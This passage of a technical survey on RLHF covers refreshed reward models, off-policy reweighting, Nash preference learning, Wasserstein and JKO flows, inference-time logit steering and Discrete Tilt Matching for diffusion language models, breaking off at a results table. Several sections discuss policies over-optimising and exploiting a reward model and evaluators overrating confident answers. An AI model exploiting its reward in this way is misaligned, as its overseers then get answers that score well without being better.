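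In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the KL from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL, with every method of combining the data. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of about 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well but still far better than the first round, which had the same number of comparisons. Refreshing the comparisons therefore helped even without adding more. Keeping all of them could have helped further because of quantity, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. Their wider range could also have helped, because in these runs the policy restarted from the starting model every round and needed a reward that was accurate throughout training.

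Combining old reward models was less useful. Averaging their scores or weights gave no clear advantage over using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, by the fourth round averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the data.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each policy from the original starting model was the most robust choice. The most successful version was therefore a series of one-shot runs, each with a better reward than the last, which weakens the case for gradual methods. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth. Moving each policy part of the way back to the starting model, much as WARP does, gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

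This isn't a fair test of small steps, though. The rounds were long and the penalty very weak, so the policy had already exploited the first reward model before anyone collected new labels. A test closer to the keep-pace argument would have stopped the first round much earlier. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

### Reusing old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to refresh the reward model without new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), retrains it on the original comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current model is likely to produce. The exact weight of a pair is

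(π(y)/π_0(y)) × (π(y′)/π_0(y′))

where π is the current model, π_0 is the starting model, and y and y′ are the two answers. With unlimited data, this gives the reward model that best fits people's preferences on the current model's outputs.

With limited data, the weights soon become very uneven. Each comparison is weighted for both of its answers, so the effective share of the comparisons is the square of the share for single answers. In the three-response example, 1,000 comparisons from the starting model have an effective sample size of about 336 at level 1 but about 4 at level 4. Reweighting also can't show that people dislike 500-word answers if every stored answer has about 100 words.

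The experiments used Pythia and Qwen models, mostly on summarising Reddit posts. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. At the start of each new stage, OCRM retrained the reward model, moved the KL reference to the latest policy and reset the optimiser. The figures are percentage win rates against reference answers.

| Task and model | Standard RL | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
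|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains on summaries are large, but most of them may not come from the reweighting. In a separate single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with a moving reference and the old reward model, and 71.7% for the full three-stage method. Moving the reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from PPO to the full method.

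The remaining third is hard to attribute to the weights either, because the language-model experiments raised them to the power 0.001, which made them almost equal. Even if the current model were e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce a pair as before, that pair would count only about 11% more. Changing the power from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect on the win rate. Retraining might have helped for another reason, for instance because a new reward model makes different mistakes, so the policy can't keep exploiting the old ones. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would test this.

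Retraining the reward model less often also worked better. Stages of 100,000 training samples gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL than stages of 50,000 or 25,000, although in theory the reward model should be retrained after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's value function, which predicts future reward, is inaccurate just after each reset. If so, this inaccuracy limits how short a stage can usefully be.

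A cruder approach selects old comparisons instead of reweighting them. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) retrained the reward model in each of two rounds on the 2,000 stored comparisons that most resembled the current model's answers. They tested four selection methods on GPT-2 Medium, with another language model as judge. Against a model trained with all 75,000 comparisons, the four versions won 36% to 40% of the time after one round and 41% to 55% after two. These results are encouraging for so little data, but the test was very small.

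### Preferences that no single reward can represent

All of these methods assume that a reward exists for the reward model to learn. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers differently. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each person is consistent, but as a population they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model would need a reward gap of log 2 = 0.69 for each preference, so the gaps around the loop would add up to 2.08, but they have to add up to zero. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a tie every time.

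Fresh labels don't stop the model from cycling between responses if people prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B. When the model mostly produces A, training moves it towards C, then towards B, and then back to A.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. The language model plays a game in which its score is the probability that its answer beats an opponent's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a distribution over answers that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the probability. A model that always answered A would lose to C two times out of three.

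Policy mirror descent doesn't reach this equilibrium, even if each step uses the win rate against the current model as the reward. If the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, their product is 0.00875, and it would have to rise to 1/27, or about 0.037, at the equilibrium. The three answers' win rates against any model always add up to 1.5, and the model's win rate against itself is always 0.5. For very small steps, the log of the product therefore changes at the rate 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, so the product stays the same and the model circles the equilibrium without getting closer. Larger steps lower the product, so the model moves away. The average of all the models along the way does approach the equilibrium, but using it means storing many models.

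A KL penalty towards a fixed reference stops the circling but changes the endpoint. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, point out that Nash learning from human feedback converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game, which isn't the one people's preferences imply. Their method, MPO, runs the penalised game until the model settles, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. They prove that each round's equilibrium is closer to the true one than the previous round's, so the final model converges without averaging. Exact rounds with a penalty strength of 0.05 give these results in the example.

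| Model | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 57.5% |
| After round 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 57.2% |
| After round 2 | 32% | 23% | 45% | 52.1% |
| After round 3 | 28% | 34% | 38% | 51.7% |
| After round 4 | 31% | 36% | 33% | 50.5% |

If the reference stayed fixed, training would end at the result of round 1. Moving the reference therefore has more effect here than under a fixed reward, where it is equivalent to lowering the penalty.

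The proof requires an opponent that changes along with the model, so it doesn't cover the practical version of MPO. To save memory, that version freezes both the opponent and the reference during each round and replaces them at the end. If a round reached its optimum, it would be one large step of ordinary mirror descent. In the example, the first round would then take the model to 84%, 2% and 14%, further from the equilibrium than it started.

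The practical version still did well in tests. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. Training on the same number of prompts without updating the opponent gave a win rate of only 30.1%, with many ties. Keeping the reference fixed throughout also gave clearly worse results. On general benchmarks, four rounds raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only from 33.2 to 34.0.

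These tests support moving the reference and the opponent more than they support the Nash argument. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension. Cycles seem least likely in that setting, and an ordinary reward might have been enough. The preference model also stayed fixed, so it could go out of date just as a reward model can. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) updates a pair of models in each round, samples an answer from each and collects fresh preferences between the answers, without assuming that any reward explains the choices.

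### The cost of fresh labels and the bias they share

*RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated human labelling effective but expensive and slow. To check whether a new batch is worth paying for, a developer can have people label a small sample of answer pairs from the current model and measure how often the old reward model agrees with them. With 200 pairs and 70% agreement, the standard error is about three points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. Agreement can also fall because the model's answers have become more alike and harder to compare, so it helps to have two people label each pair and measure how often they agree with each other. If the old reward model agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other, the money is better spent later.

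Fresh labels can correct the errors of an outdated reward model, but not a bias the evaluators have in every round. Suppose the evaluators overrate confident-sounding answers by 0.2. After ten rounds with a step size of 1, the odds of a confident answer over an equally good cautious one have risen by a factor of about 7. If the reward model instead made independent errors of 0.2 in each round, they would partly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 1.9. A single run with β = 0.1 and one reward model would produce a factor of about 7 from either kind of error, so refreshing reduces only the effect of the independent errors.

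Slower training gives overseers time to notice such a bias, but their judgement won't improve unless they get better instructions, tools or expertise between rounds. A reward model can stop changing because it already fits each new batch of biased labels, so its stability isn't evidence that the bias is gone.

The simulations by Wolf and colleagues and by Ackermann and colleagues can't measure this problem, because the same gold model labelled the training data and graded the results. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 nano, that model also did both jobs. In a real project, the developer can ask a separate group of evaluators with more time or expertise to grade a sample from every round, without using their labels for training. If their ratings stop rising while the regular evaluators' ratings keep rising, more labels from the regular evaluators are unlikely to help.

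## Moving responses instead of reweighting them: scores and Wasserstein flows

Fresh labels improve the reward, but training on it still only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. A different approach is to shift an answer the model has produced towards a better one nearby. This suits images and robot movements, which can change by small amounts, but text can't, so methods for text approximate the shift, with modest results so far.

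### Following the score

For continuous data, the score of a distribution p is the gradient ∇log p(y), which points in the direction in which log probability rises fastest. The RLHF target π∗ is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so its score is

∇log π∗(y) = ∇log π_ref(y) + ∇r(y)/β

The first term pulls y towards typical outputs of the reference model and the second towards higher reward. The normalising constant Z doesn't depend on y, so its gradient is zero and there is no need to compute Z.

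Langevin dynamics uses the score to draw samples. Each step moves y a little way along the score and adds random noise:

new y = y + h ∇log π∗(y) + √(2h) × noise

Here h is the step size, and the noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is called the drift because it is the non-random part of the movement. Under mild conditions, many small steps from any starting point produce samples from π∗.

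Suppose the reference model produces numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is y itself, and β = 0.5. The drift is then 2 − y, which would bring every sample to 2 if the noise didn't keep them spread out. The samples settle into a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1, exactly the distribution that tilting to level 2 gives. With h = 0.1, the variance settles at 1.05 instead of 1.

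Moving samples can be far more efficient than reweighting them. Reweighting one batch from the starting model to reach a mean of 3 in this example would take about 8,100 samples for each effective sample. Langevin dynamics keeps and moves every sample, but it requires the gradient of the reward.

### Two routes to a higher reward

The Fisher–Rao flow, the continuous version of tilting described earlier, reweights responses without moving them. The Wasserstein flow moves probability from each response to nearby ones. It is named after the Wasserstein distance, whose square, W²(p, q), is the smallest possible average squared distance over all ways of moving samples from p so that they become samples from q. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance requires a way to measure the distance between responses.

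If the only aim is to raise the expected reward, the Wasserstein flow moves every sample uphill, in the direction ∇r(y). Suppose a model outputs 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%. The reward is piecewise linear, rising from 0 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 2, falling to 0 at y = 5 and rising to a peak of 2 at y = 10.

| Distribution | At 0 | At 2 | At 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
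| Start | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Fisher–Rao flow at tilt level 2 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 1.72 |
| Wasserstein flow, once it stops | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |

The Fisher–Rao flow never puts probability on the answer 2, but it shifts probability straight to 10, however far away 10 is. The Wasserstein flow moves samples to 2, which the model never gave, but they get stuck there because the reward falls in both directions. Noise would let samples cross the dip in reward, but the time needed grows roughly as exp(d/β), where d is the depth of the dip. For a dip of depth 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000.

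With the KL penalty included, the Wasserstein flow is Langevin dynamics, apart from the choice of time units. Both flows with this penalty lead to the same π∗ if the reference model covers the whole space, so the choice of geometry affects the intermediate distributions and the speed. This choice matters most when training stops early or has few samples.

### The JKO step

The mathematicians Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed in 1998 how to divide a Wasserstein flow into separate steps. When the aim is to raise the reward, each JKO step chooses the next distribution to maximise

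E[r] − W²(π, π_t)/(2τ)

where π_t is the current distribution and τ is the step size. This is policy mirror descent with a squared Wasserstein distance in place of the KL divergence. The problem separates into one problem for each sample, and a sample at y moves to the point y′ that maximises

r(y′) − |y − y′|²/(2τ)

In the example, a sample at 0 moves to 0.5 if τ = 1 and to 2 if τ = 4. If τ is above 48, the sample jumps over the dip to 10, because the extra reward outweighs the distance penalty. Finding such a jump requires knowing the reward at distant points, whereas following the continuous flow requires only the local slope.

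*JKO-GRPO* uses this parallel to prove the link mentioned earlier between PPO-type updates and the Fisher–Rao flow. The KL-penalised step is the Fisher–Rao counterpart of the JKO step. TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence, and PPO and GRPO replace that limit with clipping. The proof holds exactly for the ideal step, but not for clipped updates to a real network. It also bounds how much reweighting can change a response's probability. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 2, the probability can change by at most a factor of 7.4 by tilt level 1.

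The paper tests its method on robot control. The method adds a JKO step to a version of GRPO and changes the model's weights. It samples eight actions in the same situation, then trains the model to move each action towards nearby actions that received higher rewards, which requires no reward gradient. After 400 rounds on simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% for GRPO alone. On two other sets of tasks, the gains were one percentage point or less. Each figure comes from a single training run, and part of the largest gain came from restarting episodes at intermediate points. The training targets are weighted averages of sampled actions, which makes sense for arm movements but not for sentences.

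*Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses JKO steps to retrain image generators. With a reward for looking like a dog, the average reward on small images rose from −7.71 to −0.87, while DPO lowered it to −8.18. The Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, worsened from 2.9 to 67.7. Some of this worsening is unavoidable because the original images cover ten classes and the reward favours one. With a reward for images that compress well, two simpler methods reached slightly higher rewards. The theory guarantees fast convergence only for targets with a single, well-shaped peak, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real targets generally lack one.

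### Why text resists small moves

A language model's vocabulary is a finite list, with no intermediate points between "cat" and "table". The model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, so one workaround is to let the vectors vary continuously and round each to the nearest token at the end. But the target distribution defines probabilities only for real tokens, so the rounded result depends on the values the method assumes between them. Suppose three tokens lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and should be equally likely. A method that spreads probability evenly from 0 to 5 and then rounds produces them 10%, 50% and 40% of the time.

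This problem affected the early gradient-based text samplers. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed that none of the earlier methods they examined sampled correctly from their target distributions. They designed samplers that converge to the right distribution, which produced more fluent text.

The reward's gradient is also unreliable at points between token embeddings. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that reward models train only on the embeddings of real tokens, so their output for a blend of tokens means little. A common alternative, the straight-through estimator, evaluates the reward on real tokens but passes the gradient back as if the input had been the blend. The reward is then valid, but the gradient is computed at a slightly different input from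 the one it is applied to, and this mismatch grows as the model becomes less certain which token to use.

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as the programs that check answers in reasoning training. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) notes that even when the reward is a neural network, the gradient isn't directly available if the network receives the text only after sampling. Scores for discrete text don't require a continuous space.

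### Gradient steps while the model answers

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust each answer as the model writes it. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) introduced one such method, SEA, which runs Langevin dynamics on the logits with π∗ as the target distribution. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested SEA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it often produced incoherent text. A Gemini model rated the helpfulness of SEA's answers at 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the unmodified model and 8.67 for best-of-64 sampling. SEA did better on reasoning, raising accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 84.0% to 87.8%, though best-of-64 reached 92.8%. Lin and Zhang were comparing SEA with their own method, which uses reward gradients to choose only a few tokens and lets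 the model write the rest normally.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, added a safeguard. The model writes a complete answer, and the method takes up to 20 gradient steps on its logits to increase

λ r(y) + log π_ref(y)

where λ plays the part of 1/β. It then samples a new first token from the adjusted logits. If that token differs from the old one, the model writes a new continuation, and the method keeps the change only if the reward rises. It repeats this process along the answer, skipping tokens that the model is confident about. In one arithmetic problem about the profit on a house, it replaced a multiplication sign with a plus sign, and after one more correction the answer changed from a loss of $10,000 to the correct profit of $70,000.

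The paper proves that Langevin dynamics on this objective produces samples from π∗ if the model and the reward extend to a continuous space. The proof doesn't cover the method as run, which adds no Langevin noise, stops after 20 steps and accepts only changes that raise the reward. These choices favour high-reward answers over faithful samples from π∗.

The figures below are percentages correct for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on four sets of mathematics problems. Majority vote takes the most common of eight answers.

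| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Best of 8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| GRPO training | 70.8 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |

The improvement over a single answer is large, but best-of-8 sampling achieves most of it. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the 0.8-point lead there could be noise. The lead was 2.6 points on the instruction-tuned version of the model and 3.6 on a Llama model.

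Wang and colleagues report that their method makes up to 40% fewer model calls than the sampling methods, but this counts a pass over a whole answer the same as generating one token. In a simulation on 83 AMC problems, their method took 152 seconds, compared with 136 for best-of-8. Their method also used about 26 times as much arithmetic, enough to draw roughly 200 samples per problem instead of eight. Generating samples uses the hardware less efficiently, so the fairest test would give both methods the same running time.

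It isn't clear how much the gradients contribute. The method rejected 29% to 40% of its proposed changes, compared with about 66% for ordinary resampling, which suggests the gradients help find better tokens. But ordinary resampling generates each answer from scratch, while the method changes selected tokens partway through. The reported optimiser settings would also typically move each logit by only about 0.1, changing the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 1.6 at most. Resampling the same tokens without the gradient steps would be a better baseline.

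Adjusting logits is also reweighting, one token at a time. Plain gradient steps on logits barely change the probabilities of unlikely tokens, as in ordinary policy-gradient training. The paper's optimiser partly corrects this, but the paper still reports that performance seems limited by the underlying model and the reward model. The two models must also share a vocabulary.

SEA and ∇-Reasoner aren't gradual training methods, since β stays fixed and the steps change one answer at a time. They repeat these steps for every new question, whereas training is done once.

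### A learned flow from ordinary to preferred answers

An earlier paper, *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), avoided reward gradients by training a small separate network on pairs of rejected and preferred outputs. The network learns a velocity at each point on the straight line from the rejected output to the preferred one. When the original model produces an answer, the network uses these velocities to move it towards the preferred kind. The original model's weights stay the same, so the method can work with a model that is available only through an online service.

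The outputs move, but the ideal endpoint is still a tilted distribution. The preferred outputs follow

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (probability that y beats a random answer from π_ref)

which is a tilt at level 1 with the log of the win probability as the reward. If the better answer always wins, this is exactly best-of-2 sampling, the same target as in the first round of the BOND method described earlier. Repeating the process with new comparisons would tilt the distribution further.

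Because sentences vary in length, Kim and colleagues added an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn a text into a fixed-size vector and back. They tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2 and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. The average score rose from −0.36 to 0.64 after one pass through the flow and to 2.75 after five passes through the same network, compared with 2.02 for PPO. The flow had about 1.2% as many trainable parameters as PPO.

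These results come from 100 short reviews, and the classifier that graded them also supplied the training preferences, so the test can't reveal over-optimisation. GPT-4 preferred five passes to PPO 85% of the time, and PPO plus one pass to PPO alone 99% of the time. In the second comparison, the classifier's score rose only from 2.02 to 2.18, so the win rates probably exaggerate the differences. The method also has a mismatch between training and use, because the flow learns to improve rejected answers but is applied to ordinary ones. For long texts, the autoencoder is the main obstacle, and Kim and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

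### A penalty that treats similar words as close

The Wasserstein distance can also be useful without moving any responses. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO and replaces only the KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty. If the reference model always outputs "cat", the KL penalty is infinite both for a model that always outputs "kitten" and for one that always outputs "table". The Wasserstein penalty is finite for both and smaller for "kitten", because its embedding is closer to that of "cat".

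At each position in a response, the method compares the two models' next-token probabilities by measuring how far probability must move between token embeddings to turn one distribution into the other. Calculating this exactly over the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so the method considers only nearby and likely tokens and adds a small term that makes the problem easier to solve. Each training step takes about 2.5% longer.

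The new penalty changes the shape of the optimum. Suppose the answer is one word, the penalty uses the exact Wasserstein distance, and "kitten" earns 0.3 more reward than "cat" and lies 0.2 away. At β = 1, the penalty for moving is 0.2, less than the gain in reward, so all of the probability of "cat" moves to "kitten". At β = 2, the penalty is 0.4 and none of it moves. Under a KL penalty, the odds of "kitten" to "cat" would rise by a factor of 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.16 at β = 2. The added term makes the switch less abrupt, but the result still isn't an ordinary tilt of the reference model.

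With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the new method to KL-regularised PPO in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries was 53.2%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie if that test also used 250 comparisons. A model trained with the new method solved 8.79% of programming problems at the first attempt, against 8.32% with the KL penalty.

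It is uncertain whether these gains come from measuring similarity between words. The Wasserstein penalty correlated strongly with the KL penalty during training (0.92) and tended to be milder. Calculating the distance more precisely, with 30 rounds of the algorithm instead of 10, lowered the win rate on summaries from 60.8% to 53.6%. A test with randomly shuffled embeddings would help show whether the similarities matter.

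Closeness between single tokens is also a poor guide to closeness between answers. "Increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be close, yet swapping them can reverse a sentence's meaning. Na and colleagues kept the reference model fixed, so their method is one-shot. Resetting the reference after each round would give a series of steps much like JKO steps, but a reversal that counted as a small change in one round would become part of the next reference.

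## Gradual reward tilting of diffusion language models

Text can't change by tiny amounts, but a diffusion language model builds an answer in many steps, and a gradual method can adjust each step. The most common kind, the masked diffusion model, starts with every token of the answer hidden and fills in a few positions at a time, in any order, until no token is hidden. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the visible tokens and outputs a probability distribution over tokens for every hidden position. Developers train it to predict a random share of tokens hidden from real texts.

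This design complicates RLHF because PPO and similar algorithms need the probability of a whole response. A left-to-right model provides it in a single pass, as a product of token probabilities. A masked diffusion model can fill in the same text in an enormous number of orders, and the text's probability is an average over all of them. A real network, unlike a perfect one, gives different results for different orders, so computing one order isn't enough, and even that takes many passes.

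### The discrete score

Ratios of probabilities are easier to get. *Target Concrete Score Matching* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the discrete counterpart of the continuous score as a list of ratios between the probability of a text and the probabilities of its neighbours, which usually differ from it in one token. Tilting multiplies each ratio by exp(a × the difference in reward), as it does for any two responses, so the difference in reward takes the place of the reward's gradient.

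This applies to finished texts, because a half-hidden text has no reward. During generation, the neighbours that matter are the same text with one more position filled in. If each position is visible with probability t, then filling a hidden position with token v changes the text's probability by the factor

(t/(1 − t)) × P(token = v | visible text)

So the network's ordinary predictions already give the score, up to a known factor.

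The generation time t runs from 0 to 1 as the model generates a single answer, whereas the tilt level a changes only during training. Each tilt level has its own complete generation process, so raising a means adjusting the model's predictions at every t.

### How a token's probability changes with the tilt

Let q_a(v) be the probability, at tilt level a, that a particular hidden position holds token v, given the visible text. The choice of which positions to hide doesn't depend on the reward, so tilting affects q_a(v) only by reweighting the finished answers that agree with the visible text:

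q_a(v) = E₀[exp(a r) 1[token = v] | visible text] / E₀[exp(a r) | visible text]

Here E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers, and 1[token = v] is 1 if the position holds v and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the quotient gives

d/da q_a(v) = E_a[r 1[token = v] | visible text] − q_a(v) E_a[r | visible text]

where E_a averages over answers at level a. The right-hand side is a covariance:

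d/da q_a(v) = Cov_a(1[token = v], r | visible text)

A token therefore gains probability when the answers that contain it have a higher average reward than all possible answers given that visible text. The rate also equals q_a(v) times the difference between these two averages. This is the Fisher–Rao flow for a single token, with the average reward of the possible completions in place of the reward of a whole response.

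Suppose a half-finished solution to an arithmetic problem has a hidden position that is "plus" with probability 70% and "times" with probability 30%. The finished solution is correct 20% of the time with "plus" and 60% of the time with "times". The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.32, so the probability of "times" rises at the rate 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.32) = 0.084, and the probability of "plus" falls at the same rate. The table compares a straight-line step at this rate with the exact tilt.

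| Step h | "Times", straight line | "Times", exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 114% | 56.2% |

The exact probability levels off at 56% because "plus" can also lead to a correct solution, and 56% of the correct solutions contain "times". The straight line is accurate for small steps but gives an impossible probability for large ones.

### Tilt Matching and its discrete version

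*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, December 2025) derived the relation for continuous data. Its models turn noise into data by moving each sample at a velocity that depends on its position and on t. As the tilt rises, the velocity changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the sample's direction of travel and the final reward. One version of the method takes straight-line steps, which produce the kind of error shown in the table. Another fits the exact result for a step of any size. Neither version needs the reward's gradient.

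Fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Tilt Matching raised its average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.19 to 0.45. Adjoint matching, which unlike Tilt Matching uses the reward's gradient, reached 0.22 at the same nominal tilt and 0.79 at 100 times that tilt. The two methods have the same target at the same tilt but scored differently, so at least one of them must have missed it. Tilt Matching lost about as much diversity as adjoint matching did at the heavier tilt, but gained much less reward.

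*Discrete Tilt Matching* (DTM), from April 2026, carries the idea over to masked diffusion models. A round that raises the tilt from a to a + h has four steps:

1. Freeze the current model, sample answers from it and score them.
2. Draw answers from this store and hide a random share of the tokens in each.
3. Train a copy of the model to predict the hidden tokens, giving each answer the weight exp(h r).
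4. Once the copy has converged, make it the current model and start again from a + h.

The weights turn the averages over level a into averages over level a + h, so the copy's best possible predictions are exactly those of the next tilt level. The loss is the ordinary training loss with weights added, and it never requires the probability of a whole answer. One sampled answer provides many training examples, because each draw can hide different tokens.

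Good predictions for single tokens also guarantee a good distribution over whole answers. The KL divergence from the exact distribution at level a + h to the trained model is at most the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, divided by the average of exp(h r). This bound requires generation to fill in tokens in the way that training assumed. In the experiments, the model filled in two positions at a time, starting with those it was most confident about, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

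DTM is close to the refreshed version of BOLT described earlier, but the published DTM loss doesn't divide the weights by their average for each prompt, as BOLT does. With h = 6 and a correct-or-wrong reward, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time therefore counts about 72 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. This imbalance doesn't change the ideal target, but it could slow learning on hard prompts.

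### Why one large step can collapse

If the developer weights the starting model's answers for the final tilt in one step, the effective sample size can be very low. The training signal then varies greatly between batches, and the copy learns to reproduce a few heavily weighted answers. Other good answers rarely appear when the developer samples from the copy, so later rounds are unlikely to recover them.

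*Discrete Tilt Matching* demonstrates this with a small model that finds paths through a 41-by-41 maze. The reward is higher for paths that stay away from the centre, and invalid paths score −0.4. Training with a step size of h = 2.5 raised the reward and kept a wide variety of paths, while the same amount of computation with h = 7.5 made most of the paths nearly identical. A path with a reward of 1 has 33 times the weight of an invalid one at the smaller step size and about 36,000 times the weight at the larger.

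Large steps did much less harm on Countdown, a language task in which the model has to combine three given numbers to reach a target. With equal computation, h = 6 worked better than 1.5, 3 or 12, though all four were competitive and none made training unstable. The paper's explanation is that small steps leave each round unfinished and the errors add up, while large steps set targets that are too far away.

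The type of reward probably matters too. When answers are only right or wrong, all the right ones get the same weight, so the effective share of the samples never falls below the pass rate, however large the step. LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model in this test, started with a pass rate of about 17% on Countdown. Ignoring a small reward for partly correct attempts, the effective share is about 17% at h = 6 and 60% at h = 1.5. By the earlier rule of thumb, which is to keep this share above half, the smaller step would have been the better choice. But the store held 3,840 answers, so even 17% left several hundred effective samples. With finely graded rewards, as in the maze, the share has no such minimum, because a single best answer can outweigh all the others.

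The nominal step also overstates how far the model moves. An exact step of 6 would raise a prompt's pass rate from 17% to 99%, or from 1% to 80%. After all its rounds of training, the model solved about 81% of the test questions. One likely reason is that training sampled only six answers per prompt, and at a pass rate of 1%, all six are wrong 94% of the time.

Potaptchik and colleagues suggest choosing h during training, based on the effective sample size or on how much the model's outputs change. It is harder to check whether a round reached its target, because the plot of log probability against reward described earlier needs the probabilities of whole answers. A simple substitute is to use the stored answers to predict the average reward at the next level:

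Σ r exp(h r) / Σ exp(h r)

For a prompt with a 32% pass rate and h = 1, the predicted pass rate after the round is 56%. If new samples from the trained model are correct only 45% of the time, the round fell short of the prediction. Matching 56% doesn't prove that the model is on the tilting path, since it could have reached that pass rate while no longer producing some of the correct answers.

### Reducing the noise in each step

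Even with small steps, the training signal is noisy because each sampled answer shows only one token at each position. If the answer contains "times", the loss pushes the probability of "times" towards 100%, although the right value may be 31%. Only the average over many answers gives the correct value.

Both tilt-matching methods reduce this noise with a control variate, a term that changes the individual samples but not their average. In DTM, the weighted target for token v changes from exp(h r) 1[token = v] to

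c q_a(v) + (exp(h r) − c) 1[token = v]

The average stays the same for any constant c, because the average of 1[token = v] is q_a(v), which the frozen model provides. With c = 1, exp(h r) − c is 0 for an answer with zero reward, so the copy learns to keep the old probabilities instead of imitating a wrong answer.

The benefit of setting c = 1 depends strongly on the step size h. In the example with "plus" and "times", it reduces the variance of the training signal at the start of a round by a factor of more than 200 when h = 0.1, but by only about 17% when h = 2.5 and less than 1% when h = 6. The reduction is small at these larger steps because the weights of the correct answers are far from 1. The proof that c = 1 reduces the variance covers only sufficiently small steps, yet DTM used it on language tasks with steps of 1 to 6. A constant closer to the typical weight should work better. In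 the example with h = 6, a value of about 194 would roughly halve the variance. Potaptchik and colleagues describe how to choose c to minimise the variance, but this takes extra calculation.

In the maze, removing the control variate led to a collapse similar to the one with the larger step. The example may therefore understate how much the control variate helps when many answers have rewards near zero.

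### Results on language tasks

The main experiments fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct separately for each task. Most of the rival methods adapt policy gradients to diffusion models by approximating the probability of an answer. SPG, the strongest of them, uses an upper and a lower bound on that probability. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

| Method | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku | GSM8K |
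|---|---|---|---|---|
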